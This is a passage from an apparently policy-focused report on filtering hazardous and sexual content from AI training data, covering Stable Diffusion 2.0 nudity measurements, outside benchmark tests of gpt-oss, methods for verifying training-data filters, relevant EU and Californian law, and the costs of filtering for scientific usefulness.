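(On the last point, Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, called the legal motive a reasonable assumption.)

Even the better-supported claims lack a comparison with a matched unfiltered model. Gandikota and colleagues say that training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that needing so much computation makes it hard to link a change in the data to a change in the model.

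### How much nudity remained

Researchers usually measure nudity with I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that are unusually likely to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues used both on version 2.0, and *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) used both on version 2.1. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) and *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) combined NudeNet with a broader classifier and reported the share of images that either flagged. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) ran 1,334 prompts from several collections and scored the images with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker.

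| Source and measure | Version 1.4 or 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, images with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 | – |
| Heng and Soh, exposed body parts detected | 809 | – | 555 |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*, flagged images on sexual prompts | 35% | 29% | – |
| Brack and colleagues, flagged images on sexual prompts | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Wu and colleagues, unsafe images of five kinds | 20.9% | – | 14.4% |

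(The totals for Heng and Soh are sums of their counts for separate body parts.)

The strict filter cut nudity by almost half on Gandikota and colleagues' count and flagged images by about a fifth on the two combined measures, but it brought none of these measures close to zero. Part of the difference between these results probably comes from the broader classifier, which Brack and colleagues say tends to flag some unobjectionable images. A filter for sexual content would not reduce those or pictures of violence. On the full set of prompts, *Safe Latent Diffusion* found no improvement, with 39% of images flagged for version 1.4 and 40% for 2.0.

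The evidence is split on whether the strict threshold reduced sexual output more than the loose one. The two studies that counted body parts got similar figures for version 1.4, so their other figures can be roughly compared. That comparison suggests that some nudity returned when Stability AI loosened the filter. However, Brack and colleagues directly compared the strictly and loosely filtered versions and found no increase. If they are right, the company filtered out many harmless pictures of people for version 2.0 with almost no additional reduction in sexual output.

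Someone trying to get sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2 would have had little trouble. When Heng and Soh asked for "a photo of a naked person" 1,000 times, version 2.1 produced 886 detections of female breasts and genitalia, about half as many as version 1.4. Brack and colleagues estimated that the worst of 25 prompts would produce a flagged image 87% of the time in version 1.4 and 86% of the time in both later versions. Filtering therefore lowered the average but didn't help against a user who tries several prompts.

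Wu and colleagues found that version 2.1 made fewer sexual images in response to explicit words but could still draw nude women when a prompt named certain art styles. Some paintings of nudes may have passed the filter. The model could also have pieced together nude figures from images of swimwear and sculpture and its general knowledge of bodies. Reconstructing a laboratory protocol this way would be much harder, because a model can't get the exact details by blending related examples. The remaining nudity therefore doesn't predict how much weapons knowledge would remain after filtering.

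The counts depend heavily on the detector's threshold and on which body parts are included. More than a quarter of the 809 detections were armpits. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) used a stricter threshold and fewer body parts, and counted only 209 detections for version 1.4 on the same prompts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also raised the threshold because NudeNet gives many false positives at lower ones.

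Version 2.1 has also been used to judge data filtering in general. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) concludes from the model's remaining nudity that simple filtering can't completely erase a concept. But version 2.1 used the loose threshold, so it is a poor test of strict filtering.

### Filtering compared with later corrections

Fine-tuning the finished model reduced nudity more than filtering the training data did, and it took far less training. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.4 for 1,000 steps to steer it away from nudity, and the count fell from 796 to 134. They describe the change as permanent, even for users who have the weights. There is reason to doubt this, because unlearning in language models has proved fragile.

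Brack and colleagues tested steering, which gives the model a list of things to avoid while it generates an image. With their preferred method, the share of images flagged on sexual prompts fell from 29% to 5% for version 1.4. They argue that a model must be trained on inappropriate material to be able to avoid it, an objection toxicity researchers have also raised to filtering text. Their own results don't show this problem, since steering brought the filtered versions down to 4% and 3%, slightly below the unfiltered one. As with language models, anyone who has the weights can leave the steering off.

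### Whether users went back

People who already had version 1.5 could keep using it after version 2.0 came out. Users pointed this out within hours of the release and predicted that someone would soon train the missing content back in. Mostaque encouraged users to do so, comparing the model to a pizza base to which anyone could add toppings. He said adding content to a model was much easier than removing it. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

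The models that Brack and colleagues tested six months later included three popular fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. One was based on version 1.5 and another was a blend of several 1.x models. The third, tuned for sexualised images, had 44% of its images flagged on sexual prompts, compared with 29% for the original 1.5. These models fit the common view that hobbyists preferred the older versions, but three examples chosen by researchers can't show how many users stayed with them or why. The new encoder and the need to relearn prompting were also reasons not to switch.

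Researchers also kept using the old models, but for a different reason. Heng and Soh chose version 1.4 because the methods they wanted to compare with had used it, and papers from 2026 still use it.

The backlash is a weaker precedent for weapons filters than it first appears. Many people wanted nude images, and many more wanted ordinary pictures of people, but very few language model users would notice a missing weapons protocol. Users would notice if the filter also made the model bad at biology, which is the closer parallel to what happened with version 2.0.

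### Later image models

Stability AI's next major model, Stable Diffusion XL, came out in July 2023. Wu and colleagues found that 11.3% of its images were unsafe, down from 14.4% for version 2.1, and that image quality had improved. The company did not disclose how it filtered the data, but Wu and colleagues guess that it used a similar filter and perhaps added training data on artists. If so, a developer can reduce sexual output without repeating the damage of version 2.0.

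Users made the same complaints about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024. They posted pictures of people with twisted or missing limbs, often lying on grass, and many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. Stability AI's research paper on Stable Diffusion 3 describes filtering out sexually explicit images. The company admitted that the model had fallen short of expectations and released version 3.5 that October. The users' explanation is plausible given what happened with 2.0, but it remains a guess because the model had a new architecture and there was no unfiltered version to compare it with.

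Filtering out sexual images has nonetheless become common among developers of open image models. Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability AI researchers, says in its 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext that it filtered several categories of NSFW content out of the pretraining data. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen-Image lists a filter for sexual and violent images among the first steps in preparing the data.

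Newer models can still produce a lot of exposed skin. *ScaleErasure* (2026) counted 1,042 exposed body parts, though 485 were armpits, in the output of a model that draws each image in successively finer versions.

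## What outsiders can test and verify

Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 noticed its image filter almost at once, but checking a weapons filter takes deliberate testing. Outsiders can measure fairly well how much hazardous knowledge an open-weight model has once it is released. They mostly have to take the developer's word that it filtered the data, and neither EU nor Californian law requires the developer to offer proof.

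### Tests of gpt-oss since its release

Anyone can run gpt-oss, and OpenAI says it filtered the model's pretraining data for CBRN material, which makes it the best test case. The most detailed scores since its release come from a competitor. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), dated May 11, the company compared a coding model it planned to release with gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. It ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting and did not fine-tune it. The scores, in percent, were:

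| | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 61.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 | – |
| WMDP chemistry | 73.3 | 76.5 | 65.9 | – |
| WMDP biology | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 | – |
| Molecular biology | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 33 |
| Human pathogens | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31 |
| VCT, text-only questions | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 22 |

(The last three tests are SecureBio's. The margins of error for the models are about two points on WMDP biology and cybersecurity, four on chemistry and six to nine on SecureBio's tests.)

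The filtered model, gpt-oss, scored higher than Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and the human experts on all three of SecureBio's tests. Meta also used two private tests about organisms that resemble dangerous pathogens but do less harm. On single-answer questions about practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss scored 76.5%, about five points above the other two models. On questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 50.3%, between Maverick's 46.0% and Qwen3-Coder's 51.0%. It refused 3% to 4% of the questions in these two tests.

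Meta's results support OpenAI's own figures. Before the release, a version of gpt-oss without refusals or web access scored 49% on human pathogens and 48% on molecular biology, within two points of what Meta later measured on the ordinary model. Refusals evidently make little difference to scores on these tests.

Reflection AI tested gpt-oss again in 2026, along with 12 other open-weight models, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on human pathogens.

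No government institute appears to have published a hazardous-biology score for gpt-oss. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that CAISI included gpt-oss among the American models in its first study of DeepSeek, but that study was not about weapons knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an assessment of filtering in October 2026, but it covered protein models.

### How much the tester matters

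Two groups gave gpt-oss-120b the same BioTIER prompts and got different refusal rates. Marshall and colleagues found that it refused 47.1% of the prompts it should refuse, the highest rate among the open-weight models in their 52-model panel. Reflection AI measured 61.3%.

Downloaded weights, unlike a hosted model, stay the same between tests, so the 14-point gap must come from how the groups ran the model or graded its answers. Both groups used three language models as judges, but not the same three, and one of Reflection AI's judges was gpt-oss-120b itself. Such a gap is a nuisance in a refusal test, but similar differences in method could hide the effect of a filter, since Anthropic's filter lowered its model's WMDP score by only three points.

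SecureBio launched a public dashboard in June 2026 that reduces this problem by running every model through the same procedure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that benchmarks are the only evaluations outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. Trials with people are much noisier. Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI asked 20 people without a science education to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. A trial that small could detect a filter's effect only if the effect were enormous.

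Refusals can completely hide a closed model's hazardous knowledge. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio corrects for this by scoring only the questions a model answers, but the test has just 100 questions, so Opus 4's corrected score is based on only a few, perhaps the ones that sounded least dangerous. Outsiders can remove the refusals from gpt-oss and test what knowledge remains, but they need the company's cooperation to do the same with Claude or Muse Spark.

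### Guessing at the missing model

Outsiders can't determine a filter's effect, even with a perfect measurement of the model's knowledge, because they have no matched model trained without the filter for comparison. A low score might only mean that the model is generally weak, and a high score, such as Muse Spark's, might reflect strong reasoning or a narrow filter.

Outsiders can try to estimate how a filtered model would have scored without the filter by looking at other models of the same general ability. SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its biology tests into one number using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general ability. If someone plotted the biology index against Epoch AI's index for many models, a model with an effective biology filter should fall well below the trend. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI reports a simpler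 comparison with o4-mini and concludes that gpt-oss's biology scores were "not off trend".

A subject that the filter should not have affected is a useful control. A CBRN filter should not remove text on hacking, so a filtered model should do worse in biology, relative to its rivals, than in cybersecurity. Meta's scores show the opposite. gpt-oss trails Maverick by nine points in cybersecurity, draws level on WMDP biology, and leads by about six points in molecular biology, nine on human pathogens and 13 on the VCT. Its leads over Qwen3-Coder on those last three tests are 9, 15 and 15 points. The margins of error are too wide to draw much from the differences between the biology tests, but the scores show no apparent gap in the model's knowledge of virology.

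This comparison is better than a single score but still far from conclusive. Unlike Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss reasons at length before it answers, which probably helps more on troubleshooting questions than on WMDP. Qwen3-Coder specialises in programming, which could explain both its good cybersecurity score and its poor biology score. Nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows what hazardous text those companies removed.

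Beam shows how easily the method could raise a false alarm. Reflection AI's filter did not target weapons, yet Beam has the kind of uneven scores that a chemistry filter might produce. It came first of the 13 models on human pathogens, with 61.0% to GLM-5.2's 60.7%. On WMDP chemistry it scored 62.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 77.5%. Had Reflection AI announced a chemical-weapons filter, many readers would have taken that 15-point gap as proof that it worked. (The company asked the chemistry questions without letting the models reason first, which may have hurt some of them more than others.)

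So two capable models can differ by 15 points on a hazard test for reasons that, as far as anyone has disclosed, have nothing to do with a weapons filter. In EleutherAI's experiments with matched models, broad filters lowered WMDP biology scores by 12 or 13 points. A comparison between different companies' models could easily miss an effect of that size, and it could not detect Anthropic's three-point effect. Such a comparison can rule out a filter that left a model ignorant of virology, as it roughly does for gpt-oss.

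### Publishing the data or letting an auditor in

The other way to check a filter is to look at the data instead of the model. This means checking that the filter catches hazardous text, that the developer ran it on all the training data, and that the released weights came only from the filtered data.

Publishing the filter and the dataset deals with the first of these and much of the second. Anyone can then search the dataset for a paper that should have been removed, as they can with Apertus or Evo 2. But publication doesn't prove that the model was trained only on that data, since a developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a larger one. Large companies are also unlikely to publish their data.

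An auditor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement. UK AISI considers training data curation, which reduces risk, and audits with full access, which measure it, among the most important techniques for managing open-weight models. The release of gpt-oss is a partial precedent, since outside reviewers worked with OpenAI beforehand. But METR (2025) focused on the method of the fine-tuning tests, so its review is not evidence about the data filter.

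Reading a random sample would be a poor use of an auditor's time. If an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen documents and finds nothing hazardous, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of hazardous documents is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one document in a million is hazardous, the auditor would have to read about three million. Even then, a corpus of a billion documents could contain up to a thousand hazardous ones.

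A better method is to test with papers already known to be hazardous. If the auditor mixes 300 such papers into the raw data, runs the developer's filter and finds that none gets through, the filter probably catches at least 99% of papers of that kind. The auditor could also search the final training set for the same papers, in case the developer skipped the filter for some sources. Neither test covers paraphrases, translations or kinds of hazardous text missing from the auditor's collection.

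The auditor and the developer would also have to agree on what counts as hazardous. BioTIER's narrowest tier could serve as a shared definition. Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse requests about that tier from everyone except researchers checking the filtering.

### Looking for traces in the weights

If a developer refuses to show its training data, outsiders can look for signs of excluded text in the model. The simplest test is whether the model can continue a long, distinctive passage from an excluded paper word for word. If it can, the passage was almost certainly in the training data, and the filter missed at least one copy.

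A model's failure to recall a passage is very little evidence that the passage was missing from its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) estimated that a model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data, and that recall rises steeply with the number of copies. A model usually couldn't reproduce text from a specialised paper that appeared only once or twice in the training data, even though it may have learned something from it.

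Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, since a model tends to predict text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most did barely better than guessing. Large models usually train on each document only about once, so the traces are weak. Some earlier methods had seemed to work because the unseen texts were newer than the training texts, and the methods had picked up the difference in date.

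An obvious test of gpt-oss would have the same flaw. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, so papers published after that date are almost certainly absent from its pretraining data. A tester could check whether older hazardous papers are as unfamiliar to the model as these newer ones. But the newer papers would look unfamiliar anyway, because they have new terms and subjects.

Planted markers would show more clearly whether a model was trained on a hazardous collection. The collection's publisher could insert random strings that appear nowhere else, withhold similar strings, and later test whether the model assigns higher probability to the planted strings than to the withheld ones. This would work only for documents marked before the developer collected them, and a developer could remove the markers but keep the rest of the text.

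### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a more ambitious check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted a developer to be able to convince a verifier that particular weights came from particular data. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can't choose them later to fit a false story.
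2. It saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training.
3. It gives the verifier the checkpoints, the training code and the data it says it used.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the most recent data unusually well. A model briefly remembers what it has just seen, so data that the developer listed but never used should stand out.
5. The verifier repeats some stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

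The fourth step is good at catching a developer that lists data it didn't use. A developer that falsely claims to have filtered its data does the opposite, using data it doesn't list. The verifier can't run the memory test on documents it has never seen, so catching hidden additions depends mainly on repeating the training. If a developer hid the hazardous papers in one of 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier repeated 20 at random, it would have a 2% chance of including the right one. Repeating them all would take as much computing as the original training.

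Repeating the training exactly is also difficult, because different chips round numbers differently and the small discrepancies grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer record how it rounded certain results so that a verifier with different chips could copy the rounding. They reproduced training exactly for GPT-2, a language model with about 117 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

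The verifier in these schemes sees the data, which companies would prefer to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had followed the stated procedure on data it had committed to, without revealing that data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one for an image model with 10 million parameters, which took about 15 minutes per training step. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps, so this isn't yet practical for them. The developer would also need to prove that the filter had run on the committed data, and even then the proof would not show that the filter was effective.

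With all of these methods, it is easier to prove that a model trained on a particular document, which takes only one recovered passage, than to prove that it trained on no hazardous documents. That would require accounting for everything the model learned from, including midtraining, later fine-tuning and text written by other models. Text from other models is easy to overlook, but a developer that filtered every web page could still pass hazardous knowledge on by training its model on answers from an unfiltered one.

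### What the law requires

No rule in the EU's AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice or California's training-data law requires a developer to show that it filtered out hazardous knowledge or that its filter worked, though the Code comes closest to requiring this.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains and a general description of how the provider removed illegal content. A paper on growing a virus is usually legal, so that description need not cover it. The list of domains might show that a developer had collected text from a virology journal, but not which papers it kept.

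The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and covers only models with "systemic risk". Signatories must assess several risks, including CBRN weapons, and the chapter lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard. They must describe their safeguards in a report to the EU's AI Office and make sure the safeguards are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. A signatory that relied on a filter would therefore need some evidence that it works, but signatories could use refusals and screening instead. The public may see only a summary of the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

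The chapter may not apply to gpt-oss. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, which would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations even if every chip ran constantly at its full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the presumption alone would probably not cover gpt-oss, the best-known open release with a weapons filter.

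California's training-data transparency act, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to develop generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The summary must say whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose. One sentence saying that the company filtered its data for quality and safety would probably meet that requirement.

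Another Californian law, SB 53, took effect at the same time and may do more to discourage false claims. It forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, with fines of up to $1 million. A company that falsely claimed to have filtered weapons knowledge out of such a model could break this rule. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, well above the amount used for gpt-oss, and someone would first have to discover that the claim was false.

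### Secrecy about training data

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 questions about what they reveal. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the questions had also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to reconstruct its training data. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

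The index scores companies on whether they disclose how and why they process their data, so a company could earn points by describing a weapons filter. But the score can't show whether the description is true or the filter is effective.

Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, has criticised this secrecy, particularly OpenAI's. She told Fortune that companies like to say their datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and that she wanted to show repeatedly that this is wrong. Her own group's filter covered about 410 million documents, and commercial datasets are many times larger. But a company that says it has filtered its data must already have run its filter on each document, so it could at least publish how many it removed, however large its dataset.

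## What filtering costs and why developers pay or decline

Running a filter takes little computing power, less than 1% of what training used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. For companies that sell AI to biologists, a bigger concern is that a weapons filter also removes some of the science used in drug and vaccine research. A company that hosts its models can keep that knowledge in them and control who uses it. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, but several of the best-known open-weight developers still don't report using a weapons filter.

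### Four separate costs

A developer pays for the computing that runs the filter and loses the harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake. The model may also become worse at sciences related to the hazard. If some customers need the removed knowledge, the developer has to train and maintain another model for them.

| Cost | Case | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | *Deep Ignorance*, filters with a classifier | 0.61% to 0.83% of training compute | O'Brien and colleagues |
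| | gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.6, Muse Spark | Not published | – |
| Data removed | *Deep Ignorance*, word list only | 8.4% of pretraining and 9.4% of midtraining documents | O'Brien and colleagues |
| | Medical document filter | 18% of documents flagged; half the tokens in them not medical | Rathi and Radford |
| | Protein models | 0.11% to 4.77% of database entries | Maiwald and colleagues |
| | gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.6, Muse Spark | Not published | – |
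| Weaker nearby science | *Deep Ignorance* | 0.1 to 1.7 points on MMLU; virology left out of the biology test | O'Brien and colleagues |
| | Anthropic's 2025 experiment | No significant loss | Chen and colleagues |
| | Protein models | At most 0.008 nats on non-viral proteins | Maiwald and colleagues |
| | gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.6, Muse Spark | Not published | – |
| Another model | 6.9 billion parameters | About 15,000 chip-hours | O'Brien and colleagues |
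| | gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million chip-hours | OpenAI |
| | A frontier Claude model | "Prohibitive"; no figure published | Anthropic |

(The figures for removed data include the hazardous material, so the loss of harmless data is somewhat smaller. The chip-hours are for one training run on Nvidia's H100.)

A developer can replace much of the lost data with other documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did with general biology. The loss of knowledge in nearby sciences is harder to judge, because the language-model experiments tested models mostly on school and college exam questions, not on the drug design or advanced virology that a pharmaceutical company would pay for.

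### Expert biology as a product

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biology research, in April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) promises a "deeper understanding across chemistry, protein engineering, and genomics" and names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers. In a test of predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide and said its published prices would take effect on October 5.

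The gains OpenAI advertises are often small. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the June version with GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% on laboratory work. A filter that lowered a model's medicinal chemistry score by two points would cancel most of the gain in that subject. Nobody has shown that a weapons filter has this effect, but a company selling to chemists has reason to care about losses that a general exam might not detect.

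Anthropic has similar ambitions. Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool* quotes the company's head of biology and life sciences, Kauderer-Abrams, as saying it wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. The company announced the launch of a research application in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that by October the company was working with six drug-development organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and had begun looking for drugs itself. Some of its programmes target rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, so a model that was weak in pharmacology would also hold back Anthropic's own research.

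Google puts more emphasis on research tools. *Google launches Gemini for Science tools for researchers* (Tarre, 2026) describes prototypes for generating hypotheses, testing ideas and reviewing literature, and a separate bundle for the life sciences. Google Cloud says that all 17 US National Laboratories will get access to AI co-scientist, a Gemini-based system that develops research hypotheses. These tools would be less useful if the underlying model had little knowledge of biology.

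Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how useful and dangerous biology overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter broad enough to remove most knowledge of dangerous pathogens and toxins could also remove the background knowledge for such work.

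### Access for vetted scientists

All three companies give approved researchers access to biology capabilities that they limit for others. OpenAI checks whether an applicant has a legitimate purpose, suitable oversight and adequate security, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model should still refuse to help make weapons. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, but it doesn't block suspicious answers in real time, as it does for its more widely available models.

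OpenAI lists vaccine development, medical countermeasures and biosafety among the approved uses, so some of these customers work on subjects that a filter for biological weapons would affect. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors access for developers of defences against biological threats. In its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

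Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos, which starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Biologists apply for access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also gives them more permissive versions of Opus and Sonnet.

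Google DeepMind (2026) gives trusted researchers its latest AI systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Google classes this access as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

None of these arrangements could give a vaccine researcher virology that a filter had kept out of the model.

### A large loss that Anthropic could reverse

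Anthropic has nevertheless accepted a substantial loss of usefulness in biology. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that this brought a swift backlash from AI researchers.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless questions. In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still didn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Later that month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants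 in a programme for vetted life scientists.

For professional biologists, this restriction was more drastic than any loss measured in the published filtering experiments. Anthropic said it accepted the restriction because misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company could also undo most of the restriction within about two months. If it had removed the same range of biology from the training data, lifting the restriction would have required teaching the model the missing material.

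Anthropic may still give up some biology for safety even though it decided not to rely on filtering. A classifier can restrict as much as the filters that Jerry Wei thought would take too much away from scientists, but the company can lift the classifier's restrictions for selected customers.

### Whether open-weight developers filter more

If developers simply chose the safeguards that suited their way of releasing models, filters would be most common in open-weight models, which classifiers and account checks can't protect. The developers' own accounts of their data fit this expectation only partly:

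| | Describes a filter for weapons knowledge or viruses | Describes no such filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | gpt-oss, Evo 2, ESM3 (open version) | Llama 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3, Apertus 1.5 |
| Closed weights | GPT-4o, Muse Spark | Claude Opus 5.5 |

(Anthropic removed some data from the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not name the subjects. A developer may also have used a filter without describing it.)

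The clearest evidence that developers filter more for open releases comes from the biology models, whose developers left viral data out of versions that anyone can download. OpenAI's choices partly fit this pattern. It downsampled biology data for its open model, gpt-oss, and not for o4-mini, but it has not described a CBRN filter for gpt-oss that is stronger than the one from GPT-4o.

Meta doesn't fit the pattern, since it describes such a filter for the closed Muse Spark but not for the open Llama 3. The models are about two years apart, so Meta's approach to biological risk may have changed in between.

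Some developers have explained why they released open models without relying on a filter. The Apertus team cites its models' limited abilities, and OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get elsewhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba describe their filtering without mentioning CBRN weapons and have not explained why, so there is no basis for saying they judged a filter too expensive.

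Filtering also hurts the developer if it makes the model worse at biology, while the benefit of preventing an attack goes mostly to people who have never used the model. This is true of hosted models too, but their developers have a cheaper way to reduce the risk without losing customers.

### What companies have promised and given up

Public commitments mostly concern how much risk may remain, and they let the company choose its safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company's safety framework allows it to release a "high risk" model only after safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had yet reached that level. OpenAI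 says its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

These statements neither commit a company to filtering its training data nor rule it out. A company could satisfy them with refusals and monitoring if it judged those strong enough. They would be harder to satisfy for an open-weight release without limiting what the model knows.

Released models are better evidence of what developers will give up. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 published models that they knew were worse at modeling viruses. The viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data include some that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, so the loss affects medical research as well as potential weapons development.

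Moonshot's hacking filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example among large language models. Moonshot published the drop in hacking ability that the filter was meant to cause, but that drop doesn't show how much the model lost in defensive security or ordinary programming. Stability AI accepted a much more visible loss with Stable Diffusion 2.0 but loosened its filter within two weeks.

No developer is known to have measured a loss of useful biology knowledge from a CBRN filter, published the result, and then released the language model. OpenAI was willing to pay for the computing and give up some training data to filter gpt-oss, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the model also lost useful scientific knowledge.

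### One filtered model, two versions

Kyle O'Brien has proposed a way to filter a model without taking the knowledge away from every scientist. He suggested it for closed models, in his reply to Wei. It would work like this:

1. The developer trains one base model on filtered data, through pretraining and midtraining.
2. It gives one copy the usual training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. More than 99% of users would get this version, which O'Brien thought might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.
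3. It trains another copy on the removed documents and any other sensitive material that scientists need, then gives it the usual later training too.
4. Only registered users, such as biologists, get the second version.

This avoids much of the cost that Anthropic called prohibitive, because the two versions share the most expensive stage of training. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea of the saving. If the documents it removed from pretraining (500 billion tokens) and midtraining (50 billion) were of average length, the second version would need:

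0.084 × 500 billion + 0.094 × 50 billion ≈ 47 billion tokens

The extra training would be about 8.5% of the original 550 billion tokens. The developer might have to mix in an equal amount of general text to keep the model from forgetting other subjects, which would bring the extra training to about 17%. Training a separate model would add another 100%. A narrower filter would reduce the extra training further, but the developer would still have to do the later training and safety tests twice and host both versions.

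Small experiments suggest that the second version could learn the missing material. Filtered protein models caught up on viral proteins, and Roland and colleagues restored single subjects to filtered language models with small add-ons. Such add-ons would also make hosting cheaper, because both groups of users could share the base model. It is unknown whether a large language model taught virology later would become as good at it as one trained on it from the start.

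GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, shows that a company can maintain a specialist branch of a flagship model. O'Brien's proposal would require a public model that knows much less virology than the restricted one. These two models don't fit that proposal, because OpenAI already treats the widely available GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not train GPT-Rosalind specifically on virology, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on a virology troubleshooting test.

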